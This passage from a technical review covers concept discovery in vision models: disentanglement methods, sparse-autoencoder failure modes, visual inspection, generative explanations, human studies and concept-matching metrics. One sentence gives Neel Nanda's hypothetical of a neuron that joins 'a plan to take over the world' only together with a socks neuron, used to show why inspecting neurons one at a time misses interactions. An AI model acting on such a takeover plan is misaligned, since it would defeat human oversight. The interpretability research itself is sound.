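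IMA allows the maps to overlap as long as they are perpendicular, so it needs the condition on relative sizes. Without that condition, a sky split into left and right halves could equally well be split into upper and lower halves.

Experiments on two artificial datasets confirmed the theory. Methods were scored with DCI, which is high when each discovered concept predicts exactly one true concept and vice versa. In the first dataset, four bars each affected separate pixels, and DMA recovered the concepts perfectly, scoring 1.00 against 0.24 for IMA. In the second, a single bar changed in colour, width and height on the page. IMA scored 1.00 and DMA only 0.26, because colour and width affect the same pixels. This seriously limits DMA's use for discovering attributes, since an object's colour, shape and material usually affect the same pixels.

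The larger tests used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes that vary in six factors. Leemann and colleagues resampled the scenes into three datasets, each with two of the factors correlated, trained four types of autoencoder on each dataset, and applied each discovery method to the results. DMA gave the best score in 11 of the 12 cases. Its largest gain over the autoencoder's own coordinates was 29%, from 0.497 to 0.641, when the colours of the floor and background were correlated. ICA scored 0.574 there, so DMA's gain over ICA was about 12%. In the twelfth case, DMA made the concepts 22% worse than the autoencoder's coordinates.

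They also trained a classifier on Shapes3D, a setup closer to how people use concept discovery. Here, s measures how far the two colours can differ, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation.

| Method | No correlation | s = 0.2 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own coordinates | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| IMA | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
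| DMA | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

ICA works best when the concepts are independent, and DMA works best when they are correlated. But no method scored above 0.44 with correlated concepts, even in simple scenes with six known factors. The true factors are unknown for the bird photographs in CUB, so Leemann and colleagues could only compare 30 discovered directions with the annotated attributes. One direction ran from black birds to white ones. DMA's directions usually matched the attributes better than those of PCA or ICA.

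These guarantees don't carry over directly to SAEs, which have more directions than dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs do not, in general, recover the true features. It proves that an SAE with enough units can recover them in the limit where almost every activation contains just one. The activation for a patch of plain sky may come close to that limit, but the activation for a whole street scene does not, because it contains many features.

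A small amount of supervision helps considerably. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) assume a general dataset and several versions of it filtered by concept, such as one with only pictures of dark red objects. Recovering n concepts typically takes about n + 2 datasets in total, so seven are enough for five concepts even if the images vary in a thousand ways. The method doesn't need to know which concepts each filter used, but for every pair of concepts, some dataset must filter by one and not the other. Rajendran and colleagues tested recovery only on synthetic data with two to four concepts.

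### Split, absorbed, merged and nameless concepts

In practice, someone who compares discovered units with a list of human concepts meets a few typical mismatches.

Splitting spreads one human concept over several units. For example, one unit may respond to striped animals and another to striped clothes, with no unit for "striped" in general. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how language-model researchers test for this with linear probes limited to a few units. They find the best single unit for a known concept and check whether adding more units raises the F1 score by over 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected.) If the animal unit detects 60 of 100 striped pictures without false alarms, its F1 is 0.75. Adding a clothes unit that detects another 35 raises it to 0.97, so "striped" counts as split. Splitting is inconvenient, but a program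 can work around it by treating a picture as striped whenever either unit is active.

Absorption, in which a specific unit takes over some of a general unit's cases, is harder to notice. If a layer represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "spotted coat" as (0, 1), a Dalmatian has the activation (1, 1). An SAE with one unit for each concept needs both units to reconstruct this activation. If the second unit instead points along (1, 1), it can reconstruct the activation by itself, which is sparser. The "dog" unit is then zero for Dalmatians. The images that activate the "dog" unit most still all show dogs, so looking at them does not reveal the gap. Once found, the gap can be repaired in the same way as splitting.

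*C$^{2}$R* (2026) proposes a training penalty against both faults and reports less absorption than in several other SAEs. It also measures overlap between units as each direction's highest cosine with any other direction, averaged over all units. The results come from language models, so it is uncertain how much the penalty would help with images.

Merging combines several human concepts into one unit, as with the beaches. Leemann and colleagues give the example of ResNet50 labelling a traffic light at night "jack-o'-lantern". Separate concepts for darkness and pumpkins show that darkness contributed to the error, and most training pictures of jack-o'-lanterns do have dark backgrounds. With a single concept for "pumpkin in the dark", a user could easily conclude that the classifier had detected a pumpkin.

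Very strong correlation can also make the scores misleading. In the classifier test, ICA's score improved from 0.31 to 0.41 as the correlation became stronger. Leemann and colleagues explain that the two colours then behave almost like one concept, which makes the task easier. Separating a merged concept requires pictures in which its parts occur separately, or another layer or method that distinguishes them, because grouping units can't separate it.

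Some units correspond to no existing word. For example, the "Elsewhere" units in DINOv2 respond to everything in a picture except the rabbit. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that CLIP represents visual patterns specific to a country, from landmarks to sporting events. Annotators wouldn't normally list "looks as if it is in this country" as a property. A user who gives such a unit a short name like "architecture" may then find it active on a stadium crowd.

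### Correct answers from wrong concepts

A mismatch often goes unnoticed because a program can use the wrong concepts and still get the right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which a neural network extracts concepts from an image and fixed logical rules turn them into a decision. Training usually checks only the decision, so the system can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts lead to the right decisions.

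In one example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network labels both as a red light, the car will still stop every time. But an emergency vehicle may go through a red light as long as there is no pedestrian. If it uses the same network, it will drive on when there is a pedestrian. Even under the original rule, the explanation "I stopped for a red light" is wrong when the car stopped for a pedestrian. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be worthless, because it would be about the symbol "pedestrian" and not about people on the road.

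The kind of error determines whether someone can repair the concepts afterwards. For example, suppose a network reads handwritten digits and a rule then reports whether the digit is even.

| True digit | Permutation | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Answer to "is it even?" | always correct | always correct |
| After renaming | both digits correct | one digit still wrong |

In the permutation, the network labels every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4. A person who looks at a few pictures for each symbol can swap the two names, and the network will then also work for other tasks, such as addition. In the collapse, both digits get the same symbol, so renaming can't separate them. The network's activations may still distinguish a 4 from an 8, but recovering that difference requires learning a new concept from them.

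Training on several tasks can prevent some collapses. If the symbols must also be enough to answer "is it greater than five?", 4 and 8 need different ones. But 0, 2 and 4 have the same answers to both questions, so they could still share a symbol. Marconato and colleagues list other remedies, including labeling some concepts and requiring that the image can be reconstructed from the concepts. They conclude that preventing shortcuts without extensive annotation is an open problem.

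An unsupervised method is not trained to make decisions, so it cannot make correct ones for the wrong reasons, but its symbols can still duplicate or mix human concepts. The Neural Concept Binder, for example, has more than one symbol for grey, and one of them also covers red. A person can give the duplicates the same name, but renaming cannot separate grey from red in the symbol that covers both.

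### Whose concepts count

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that the fixed list of human concepts assumed so far does not exist, because a concept is interpretable only to a particular person. For example, "intraepithelial" is useful in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to most patients. The factors that physically produce an image also cannot replace a person's concepts. A colour-blind person may not see a difference in wavelength that is present in the image, and someone who knows nothing about the biology of ripening can still recognise a red apple.

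They define alignment by imagining that a person has one knob for each concept they understand. The person turns a knob, say for temperature, and watches which numbers in the model change. Two conditions must hold for the name "temperature" to transfer to one of those numbers:

- The number changes only when that knob turns.
- It always moves in the same direction, either up or down, as the knob turns further.

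The second condition requires more than disentanglement, because a number could depend on temperature alone but vary so erratically that nobody could work out what it meant. The definition does, however, allow duplicates. If one number gives the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, both can be named "temperature". For concepts that need several numbers, such as a position in the image, the person matches the whole group of numbers at once.

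Marconato and colleagues don't require a model's concepts to match human ones perfectly. People can usually communicate despite small differences in meaning, and a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a "red" that its user understands but perhaps not a "blue". However, like Chiaburu and colleagues, they doubt that sparsity or perpendicular directions make concepts understandable. Generic labels don't guarantee this either, because the annotators may have used a word differently from the expert who will read the explanation.

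The opposing view is that a fixed human vocabulary defeats the purpose of discovery. Rocchi and colleagues note that labelled concept lists may be incomplete and reflect the choices and biases of their creators, so they use labelled concepts only as a partial check. If small groups of SAE directions can reproduce the labelled concepts, the dictionary is more plausible, and its remaining directions may represent new concepts. If none of the labelled concepts appear, they would doubt the whole dictionary.

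The two positions suit different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. A program whose rules mention pedestrians needs a unit that matches what the people who wrote the rules mean by "pedestrian". Someone who wants to know why a classifier fails at night may learn more from a unit that nobody had thought to label.

However, a unit's unfamiliarity is not evidence of a discovery. Rocchi and colleagues cite findings that even random dictionaries can do about as well as trained ones on automatic interpretability scores. A better test is to change the unit and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that changing units that respond to bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. The same test works for a unit without a name, provided that someone can predict the effect in advance.

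## Inspecting discovered concepts by eye

A discovered unit or symbol has no name, so someone has to look at images to find out what it responds to. People usually view the nine or sixteen images with the highest activations and label the unit "beak" if they all show beaks. But a program will use the unit on every image it receives, including many that activate it only weakly, and viewing only the top images provides little information about those.

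### Five steps for one concept

1. View images from the whole activation range: strong, middling, weak, and zero. Images that show the suspected concept but leave the unit at zero are the ones that expose absorption, such as the Dalmatians missing from a "dog" unit.
2. Locate the concept in the image, for example by marking the patches where the unit is most active. Beaks always come with heads, so a row of whole bird photographs can't show which of the two the unit responds to.
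3. Compare with near misses. For "beak", these could be a bird with its beak hidden, or a pointed orange object that isn't a beak.
4. Change the concept and look at the result, either by editing the image or by changing the code and generating a new image from it.
5. Look at neighbouring concepts, meaning those with similar directions or those active on the same images. They reveal duplicates and splits.

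The resulting description fits the images the person has already seen, so it needs a test on new ones. One option is to show someone 20 new pairs of images, where only one image in each pair activates the unit, and have them pick that image using only the description. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. It also helps to include units from a network with random weights, without saying which they are. If those units look just as coherent, coherence is weak evidence that the trained network learned anything.

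### How many images are enough

Suppose that a share p of the images that activate a unit show something other than its main concept. The probability that n randomly chosen images all miss this second meaning is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

| Share of other images | Missed with 9 images | Missed with 29 images | Images needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 63% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 91% | 75% | 299 |

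The formula assumes a random sample, but the strongest images aren't one. If a unit is active on 900 images of beaks and 100 of bananas, and every banana is in the weaker half of the activations, then the top nine images will always be beaks, as will the top 400. Sampling at random from the weaker half works much better. Bananas make up a fifth of that half, so a sample of 14 images will include no bananas only 4% of the time.

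Whether the bananas matter depends on how a program uses the unit. If it counts the unit as active only above a threshold, and bananas never activate the unit that strongly, they do no harm, and the sample should come from activations above the threshold.

People also overlook odd images. Someone who notices only half of them needs to view 59 images to have the same chance of catching one as someone who notices them all has with 29. For an SAE with 12,288 units, viewing even 29 images per unit means viewing about 356,000 images, which takes almost 200 hours at two seconds each. People therefore tend to inspect only the units that matter for a task or let a language model propose names first.

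### The Neural Concept Binder's four questions

*Neural Concept Binder* organises inspection around four questions that a person can ask about a symbol such as H5.

| Question | What the person sees | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What are examples of this concept? | stored exemplars, or other images with the same symbol | one symbol for both grey and red |
| Why does this object have H5 and not H1? | examples of both symbols side by side | two symbols for the same colour |
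| What if this object had H1? | an image decoded after swapping in a stored H1 block | a block that changes shape as well as colour |
| Which concepts are similar to this one? | the distances between block encodings | encodings that are close although the objects look different |

The first three questions are about the list of symbols, which a person can edit directly. The fourth is about the continuous encodings from which the Binder derived the symbols. If a red object and a grey one have almost the same encoding, the problem is in the encoder, and editing the list won't fix it.

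Answering the "what if" question requires a decoder, which the Binder takes from SysBinder. CLIP and DINOv2 come without one, so answering the question for an SAE unit requires adding an image generator. The decoded image shows only what the decoder draws for a block, and a classifier that receives the same block may respond to something else in it.

The Binder's experiments on correcting concepts used simulated human feedback and GPT-4, so they did not measure how long real people take to answer these questions or how often they misread the examples.

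### Generating an image with more of the concept

Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, build the "what if" question into a classifier for photographs. They object that the strongest images don't show which feature in them activates a concept. Their method, VisCoIN, starts from an existing classifier and an existing image generator and leaves both unchanged. A small network computes concept activations Φ(x) from the classifier's inner layers, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. A translator Ω converts the same activations into an input for the generator G, which draws the reconstruction

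$$\tilde x = G(\Omega(\Phi(x))) .$$

To inspect one concept, a person multiplies its activation by a factor λ, leaves the others unchanged, and regenerates the image. Setting λ = 0 removes the concept, and λ = 4 exaggerates it. Exaggerating one concept that matters for the bronzed cowbird gives the bird a larger red eye. Factors above about 4 are unreliable because they give the generator inputs unlike those it normally receives.

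Subtracting one generated image from the other helps locate the change, but dark features require some care. If the concept adds black feathers, the pixel values fall, so the change shows up only when one reverses the order of subtraction or takes the absolute difference.

Parekh and colleagues tested whether a concept changes different images in the same way. For each concept, they took the 100 images on which it was most active and generated two versions of each, one without the concept and one with twice its highest activation. They then measured how well a linear classifier could separate the two versions in new images, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

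| Method | Faces | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAEM | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| FLINT | 83% | 73% | 70% |
| VisCoIN | 86% | 85% | 83% |

A concept can score highly even if it changes more than one feature, because a classifier can separate the two versions of the images just as well when two features always change together. In the face images, one VisCoIN concept changed both squinting and beards. With a different generator, the average score for faces rose to 94%, but one concept changed both the smile and the length of the hair.

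When two features change, a viewer also can't tell whether the concept combines them or the generator learned from its training photographs that they usually occur together. If the generator can't draw a feature, the viewer won't see a concept that depends on it.

The second test checks whether the concepts affect the prediction. For birds, removing every concept whose relevance was above 0.1 (on a scale up to 1) typically lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.25, compared with 0.03 for the same number of random concepts. Part of this effect comes from the training, because one term in the loss rewards reconstructions that the original classifier assigns to the same class as the photograph. Without that term, the effect at a threshold of 0.2 fell from 0.146 to 0.001, although the reconstructions looked slightly more like the originals. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a strong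 version of the term may make the generator add spurious features that the classifier picks up.

The reconstructions also lose a lot of information. VisCoIN's classifier correctly classified 79% of the bird photographs but only 58% of their reconstructions. Anyone using these images should therefore first compare the plain reconstruction (λ = 1) with the photograph. If the reconstruction already gets the relevant part of the bird wrong, the exaggerated version does not show what the concept represents.

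### Images optimised to activate a unit

Activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation, is an older technique that starts from noise or a photograph and adjusts the pixels until a unit is as active as possible. FLINT uses this technique. For a concept that VisCoIN shows as a yellow head, FLINT's optimised image contains repeated patterns in which the head is hard to recognise.

Optimised images can also be misleading without looking odd. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the network processes photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process optimised images differently from photographs. Optimised images are therefore best used to suggest a description, which must then be confirmed using photographs.

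### Studies with human participants

Most of the well-known studies date from 2019 to 2023 and concern image classifiers that are now old. The studies' results depend heavily on what participants had to do.

Tests of whether a set of images looks coherent give the best results. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people six image segments at a time, five from one ACE concept and one intruder. People found the intruder 99% of the time, against 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. In another test with 30 people, participants could tell an ACE concept from random segments of the same class 96% of the time. They agreed much less on what to call the concept, with 56% on average choosing the most common word or a synonym.

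Recognising a concept in a new image is harder. In the HU-MCD study, people correctly matched regions to ACE's concepts less than half the time. The intruder test may also be too easy when the intruder looks nothing like the other images. To test CRAFT, Fel, Picard and colleagues showed 36 experts and 37 laypeople five crops, including one intruder. The experts found it 70% of the time and the laypeople 61%. After CRAFT's recursive step split the concepts, the figures were 75% and 67%, but only the laypeople's gain was statistically significant.

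Users usually want to predict what a model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people do this, with 1,150 participants. Participants studied images along with the model's predictions and heat maps explaining them, then predicted the model's answers for new images. In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and in the second it identified leaves. The third used two kinds of fox that a classifier confused. Some heat maps were much more useful in one of the first two tasks than in the other, and none helped with the foxes. When Fel, Picard and colleagues ran the same benchmark with CRAFT, its concepts helped in the first two tasks but not with the foxes. Discovered concepts can therefore teach people something that heat maps don't, at least where the classifier relies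 on a cue that people can see and name.

Explanations can also create too much trust. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used nearly 1,000 participants to test two heat-map methods and two methods that justify a prediction by pointing to similar parts of training images. Participants tended to believe explained predictions even when they were wrong, and the explanations didn't let them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Someone who reads a unit's proposed name before inspecting the unit is in a similar position, so it is better to describe the images before reading the name.

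*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that the units of larger image models were no easier for people to understand. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then judged which of two new images activates it more. In over 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine models, none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which dates from 2014.

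*Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024) compared single neurons with directions from sparse dictionaries in experiments with 560 participants. People found the sparse directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers. This is direct human evidence for dictionary methods, whereas much of the other evidence comes from automatic scores.

People can also use only a limited number of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) puts the limit at 32 or fewer, based on a study with 125 people, while the methods of the time used hundreds or thousands. This limit is hard to meet. VisCoIN, for example, has 256 concepts for birds, and an average of 27 have a relevance above 0.2 for a given species. When Parekh and colleagues let the classifier use only the 16 most active concepts in each image, its accuracy fell from 79% to 59%.

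In a specialised field, the right judges are people who know its concepts. In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on more than 40,000 images of single blood cells. The SAE also found relevant features of cell shape in bone-marrow images, and medical experts validated them. A crowd worker could have seen that such images look alike, but might not have known whether the similarity matters to a haematologist. The experts' agreement is good evidence that the concepts are meaningful in haematology. It doesn't show whether experts can predict a unit's response to a new cell, which a test like the one by Zimmermann and colleagues would measure.

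### The cat and car neuron

A neuron in InceptionV1 shows how much a description can depend on the observer. In 2020, a paper co-written by Nick Cammarata presented it as an example of polysemanticity. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the description, which says the neuron "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". No obvious category includes all three, so the neuron became standard evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts in a single neuron.

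On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew this reading in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. In extracts reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata says he had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common. He advises describing a neuron without listing groups of nouns. He reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by different kinds of object, such as dogs and cars.

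His evidence includes images that the old description, "cats and cars", doesn't predict. Fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. An article in Hindustan Times reports that pool tables, which have V-shaped corners, activate it too, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't. An inspection should look for near misses like these.

However, a shared V shape doesn't prove that the neuron detects only that shape. Testing this would require images of a cat without a visible V and of a V on an object that is neither a cat nor a car, matched as closely as possible in other respects. If the neuron responds equally to all V shapes, "V shape" is a sufficient description. If it responds more to a cat than to an equally pointed flame, it also carries information about cats. The essay's 30 October revision apparently allows for something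 like this. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a news aggregator's summary, the revised version still describes the neuron as detecting cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata extends the argument to neurons in general. He thinks a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron in a language model that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". On this view, a neuron is often called polysemantic only because nobody has yet found a good explanation for it.

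His figures come from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, he judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, whereas his 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. A sample of 500 estimates this share to within about four percentage points, but deciding what counts as one meaning adds more uncertainty than the sample size does. Mowshowitz also cautions against treating the difference between audits as a like-for-like improvement.

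Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks Cammarata's essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Almost any set of images has something in common if the description is vague enough. "Pointed" is more specific than "has edges", but it still covers a huge variety of things. Testing how well a description predicts the neuron's response to new images would be more informative than checking whether it fits in one phrase. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

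Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. His example is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world only when a neuron for socks is also active. Inspecting neurons one at a time would miss this interaction. He also argues that researchers have to explain how the neurons connect.

The InceptionV1 neuron is a poor "cat" detector under either reading because it is also active for cars, so the disagreement matters less than it seems for somebody who wants to use the neuron in a program. With the new reading, they could try a rule about pointed shapes and anticipate errors with pool tables, which the old description gave no reason to expect. The new reading also weakens the case for treating every odd-looking unit as a mixture to be split. It is worth checking whether a unit's images share a shape, pose or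 texture before splitting it.

### Trusting an inspected concept

Inspection is good at exposing wrong rules. *Neural Concept Binder* describes a classifier that uses the Binder's symbols to recognise classes of scenes, such as those with a large grey cube. The explanation for this class contained five symbols, and their examples showed that four covered grey and one stood for large. None stood for a cube, so a person would read the rule as "a large grey object". If that reading is right, a large grey sphere could fool the classifier.

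The same experiment shows how much such a reading depends on interpretation. For a class with a large blue sphere, one symbol covered both small and blue objects, and another covered blue, green and purple ones. The reading "a blue sphere" makes sense because two other symbols clearly stood for blue, but a person has to choose which meaning of a mixed symbol the classifier relies on.

A direct test can support an interpretation made by eye. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map of a classifier's activations which suggested that the classifier used noodles as a cue for "wok". Adding noodles to the corner of an image then fooled the classifier 45% of the time, which largely confirmed the idea.

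Inspection is also much better at ruling out a meaning for a unit than at confirming one. A few clear photographs of bananas among the images that activate a unit are enough to show that it doesn't mean "beak". But if 29 random images from that set all show beaks, a second meaning that accounts for a tenth of the unit's activations could still have been missed, with a probability of about 5%. This may be good enough for exploring a collection of photographs, but not for a unit that a car uses to detect pedestrians, where even one wrong activation in a hundred could matter. The more dangerous error there is a pedestrian who does not activate the unit, and estimating how often that happens requires images in which somebody has already marked the pedestrians.

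## Matching discovered concepts to labelled ones

With labelled images, we can measure how well each unit fits each concept. Precision is the share of the unit's active images that have the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images on which the unit is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

Matching means choosing, for each labelled concept, the unit or group of units that agrees with it best.

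### One unit per concept

The simplest rule gives each concept its highest-scoring unit, even if two concepts end up with the same one. Greedy matching and the Hungarian algorithm forbid sharing. Greedy matching repeatedly takes the best remaining pair, whereas the Hungarian algorithm, as with units from different SAE runs, finds the pairing with the highest total. Suppose that unit p responds to red and orange objects alike, and that two units have these F1 scores:

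| | Unit p | Unit q |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| orange | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If sharing is allowed, both colours match p, which shows that p merges them. The Hungarian algorithm pairs red with q and orange with p, because 0.65 + 0.60 is the highest total. Both pairs look acceptable, so the merging goes unnoticed. Greedy matching pairs red with p and leaves orange with q, at 0.10, which makes it look as if the SAE had hardly learned orange.

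None of these rules can handle splitting. Suppose that we have eight images and that the first four are striped.

| Units | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| b | 3, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| a or b | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

One-to-one matching selects only unit a, which misses half of the striped images, although the two units together detect all of them with one false alarm.

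### Groups of units

Klotz and colleagues match each concept to a group of units with a procedure called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP).

1. Count a unit as active on an image if its value is above zero.
2. List the images that have the concept, and find the unit that agrees best with this list.
3. Add the unit to the group, and cross off the images on which it is active.
4. Find the unit that agrees best with the images still on the list, and repeat.
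5. Stop when another unit no longer raises the F1 score of the whole group, or when the group reaches a maximum size k. The group counts as active whenever any of its units is.

In the example, FBMP picks unit a and crosses off images 1 and 2. Unit b agrees well with the remaining images, 3 and 4, so FBMP adds it to the group, which raises the score to 0.89.

To choose each unit, Klotz and colleagues recommend a score that gives more weight to precision than F1 does:

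$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5 .$$

Suppose that a third unit, c, is active on images 1 to 6. Its F1 of 0.80 is the highest of the three, so a search guided by F1 picks c first. The search then stops, because c covers all four striped images. With β set to 0.5, a scores 0.83 and c scores 0.71, so the search picks a, then b, and reaches an F1 of 0.89. Favouring precision helps here because units added later can cover images that the first unit missed, but they can't remove its false alarms.

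Crossing off images prevents the search from choosing several units that match the same images. Klotz and colleagues compared FBMP with taking the ten units with the highest individual F1 scores. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 units on COCO, the simpler method scored 0.16 and FBMP 0.40, after a correction for chance. When they allowed groups of up to 20 units, half of the 312 bird attributes in CUB used five or fewer. Average scores changed little beyond three units, and they use three as the default limit. If an attribute needs more than ten units, the SAE has probably not learned it.

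FBMP repairs splitting only when each unit covers some of a concept's cases, such as striped animals and striped clothes. Klotz and colleagues also give the example of "striped belly" split into a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies. That concept is present only when both units are active, but an FBMP group is active when either one is, so a bird with striped wings and a plain belly would count as a match. The paper's formula for the final score also combines the units with "and", while its algorithm uses "or". With "and", units a and b would score zero because they are never active on the same image.

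One unit can also belong to several groups. For example, the groups for "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all include a general unit for yellow. This overlap is a reasonable description of what the SAE has learned, but a program that reads the three groups separately could report a yellow crown on a bird with only a yellow throat.

Treating every value above zero as active discards the strength of the activation. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately, to avoid rewarding a unit whose weak activations indicate one concept and whose strong activations indicate another. They also tested a matching method that uses activation strength, which was competitive on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries but scored close to zero on CUB after the correction for chance. Still, a program that applies a higher threshold to a unit should repeat the matching with that threshold,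 since weak activations may account for most of the false alarms.

### Chance matches and the linear-probe ceiling

Larger dictionaries match labelled concepts better even if their units are random. Suppose that four of eight images are striped and each unit is active on four images chosen at random. The chance that a unit is active on exactly the striped images is 1 in 70. With 128 units, the chance that at least one matches is 84%, and with 4,096 it is practically certain. Perfect accidental matches are far less likely with thousands of images, but the best score among random units still rises with the number of units.

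Klotz and colleagues found that the scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 units. They therefore subtract an untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. Choosing the groups on one set of images and scoring them on another also helps when there are enough labels.

A low score can mean that the SAE failed to isolate a concept or that the image model's activations never contained it in an accessible form. To separate these causes, Klotz and colleagues train a linear probe for each attribute on the original activations and score its yes-or-no answers in the same way. For example, if the best group of units scored 0.45 for an attribute and the probe scored 0.50, a better SAE could add little, but if the probe scored 0.90, the low score would be due to the SAE.

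The probe they call an upper bound isn't a strict one, because a group of units joined by "or" is a nonlinear rule, which can sometimes recover a concept that no linear probe can. Label errors also lower both scores.

### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, using the training images of CUB and COCO. Their dictionaries had 128 to 4,096 units. FBMP did better than one-to-one matching for all four SAE types on both datasets, and its advantage on CUB was greater with DINOv2 than with CLIP.

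On CUB with CLIP, every SAE scored well below the linear probes, so the activations contain attribute information that the SAEs do not isolate in a few units. Scores on COCO were higher, probably because its labels are ordinary objects such as "giraffe", which differ from each other more than bird attributes do.

The best dictionary size depended on the type of SAE and the dataset. On CUB with CLIP, the corrected score peaked at 256 units for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. On COCO, the scores mostly kept rising or levelled off. The decline on CUB may be due more to the small dataset than to dictionary size. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the reconstruction error on CUB's test images grew with the dictionary, which suggests overfitting, whereas on COCO it fell. The results therefore don't show that a large dictionary trained on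 millions of images would match labelled concepts badly.

The images behind individual matches reveal several kinds of failure:

- A group matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange underparts. It had captured the colour but not its location.
- None of the top four images for "purple underparts" had them. Purple underparts are rare in CUB, so the SAE had few examples to learn from.
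- The top images for "sports ball" all showed tennis, including one without a visible ball.
- Some birds with striped breasts counted as errors because their labels were wrong.

### Editing one attribute at a time

The tennis unit would score well on ordinary photographs, because balls and tennis usually occur together. We can test whether a unit responds to the ball by removing the ball and keeping everything else. Klotz and colleagues used the image editor FLUX.2 to build two sets of image pairs for this kind of test.

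| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | replace one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast with a spotted one | remove all objects of one kind |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

Their TAPAScore measures whether the matched units respond correctly. Take the group matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and let δ_add be 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it doesn't change. Define δ_rem in the same way for the attribute that the edit removes. Averaging over all pairs gives

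$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

Suppose an edit makes a solid belly striped. If the "striped" group switches on but the "solid" group stays on, the pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. A perfect response contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, the maximum is 1.

For TopK SAEs on CUB with CLIP, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 units, while the TAPAScore, which measures how well units respond to the edits, peaked early and then fell sharply. This may be because large dictionaries have units for particular species. A unit for one striped species would match the label "striped" fairly well, but adding stripes to another bird's belly wouldn't activate it.

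On COCO with CLIP, the TAPAScore also fell in the largest dictionaries, except with Matryoshka, whose scores were lower overall. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka's TAPAScore on synCUB was highest in the largest dictionaries. The advice to use a moderate dictionary size is therefore better supported for CLIP than for DINOv2. In a separate test with 1,024 units, 16 or 32 active units per image gave the best compromise between the two scores.

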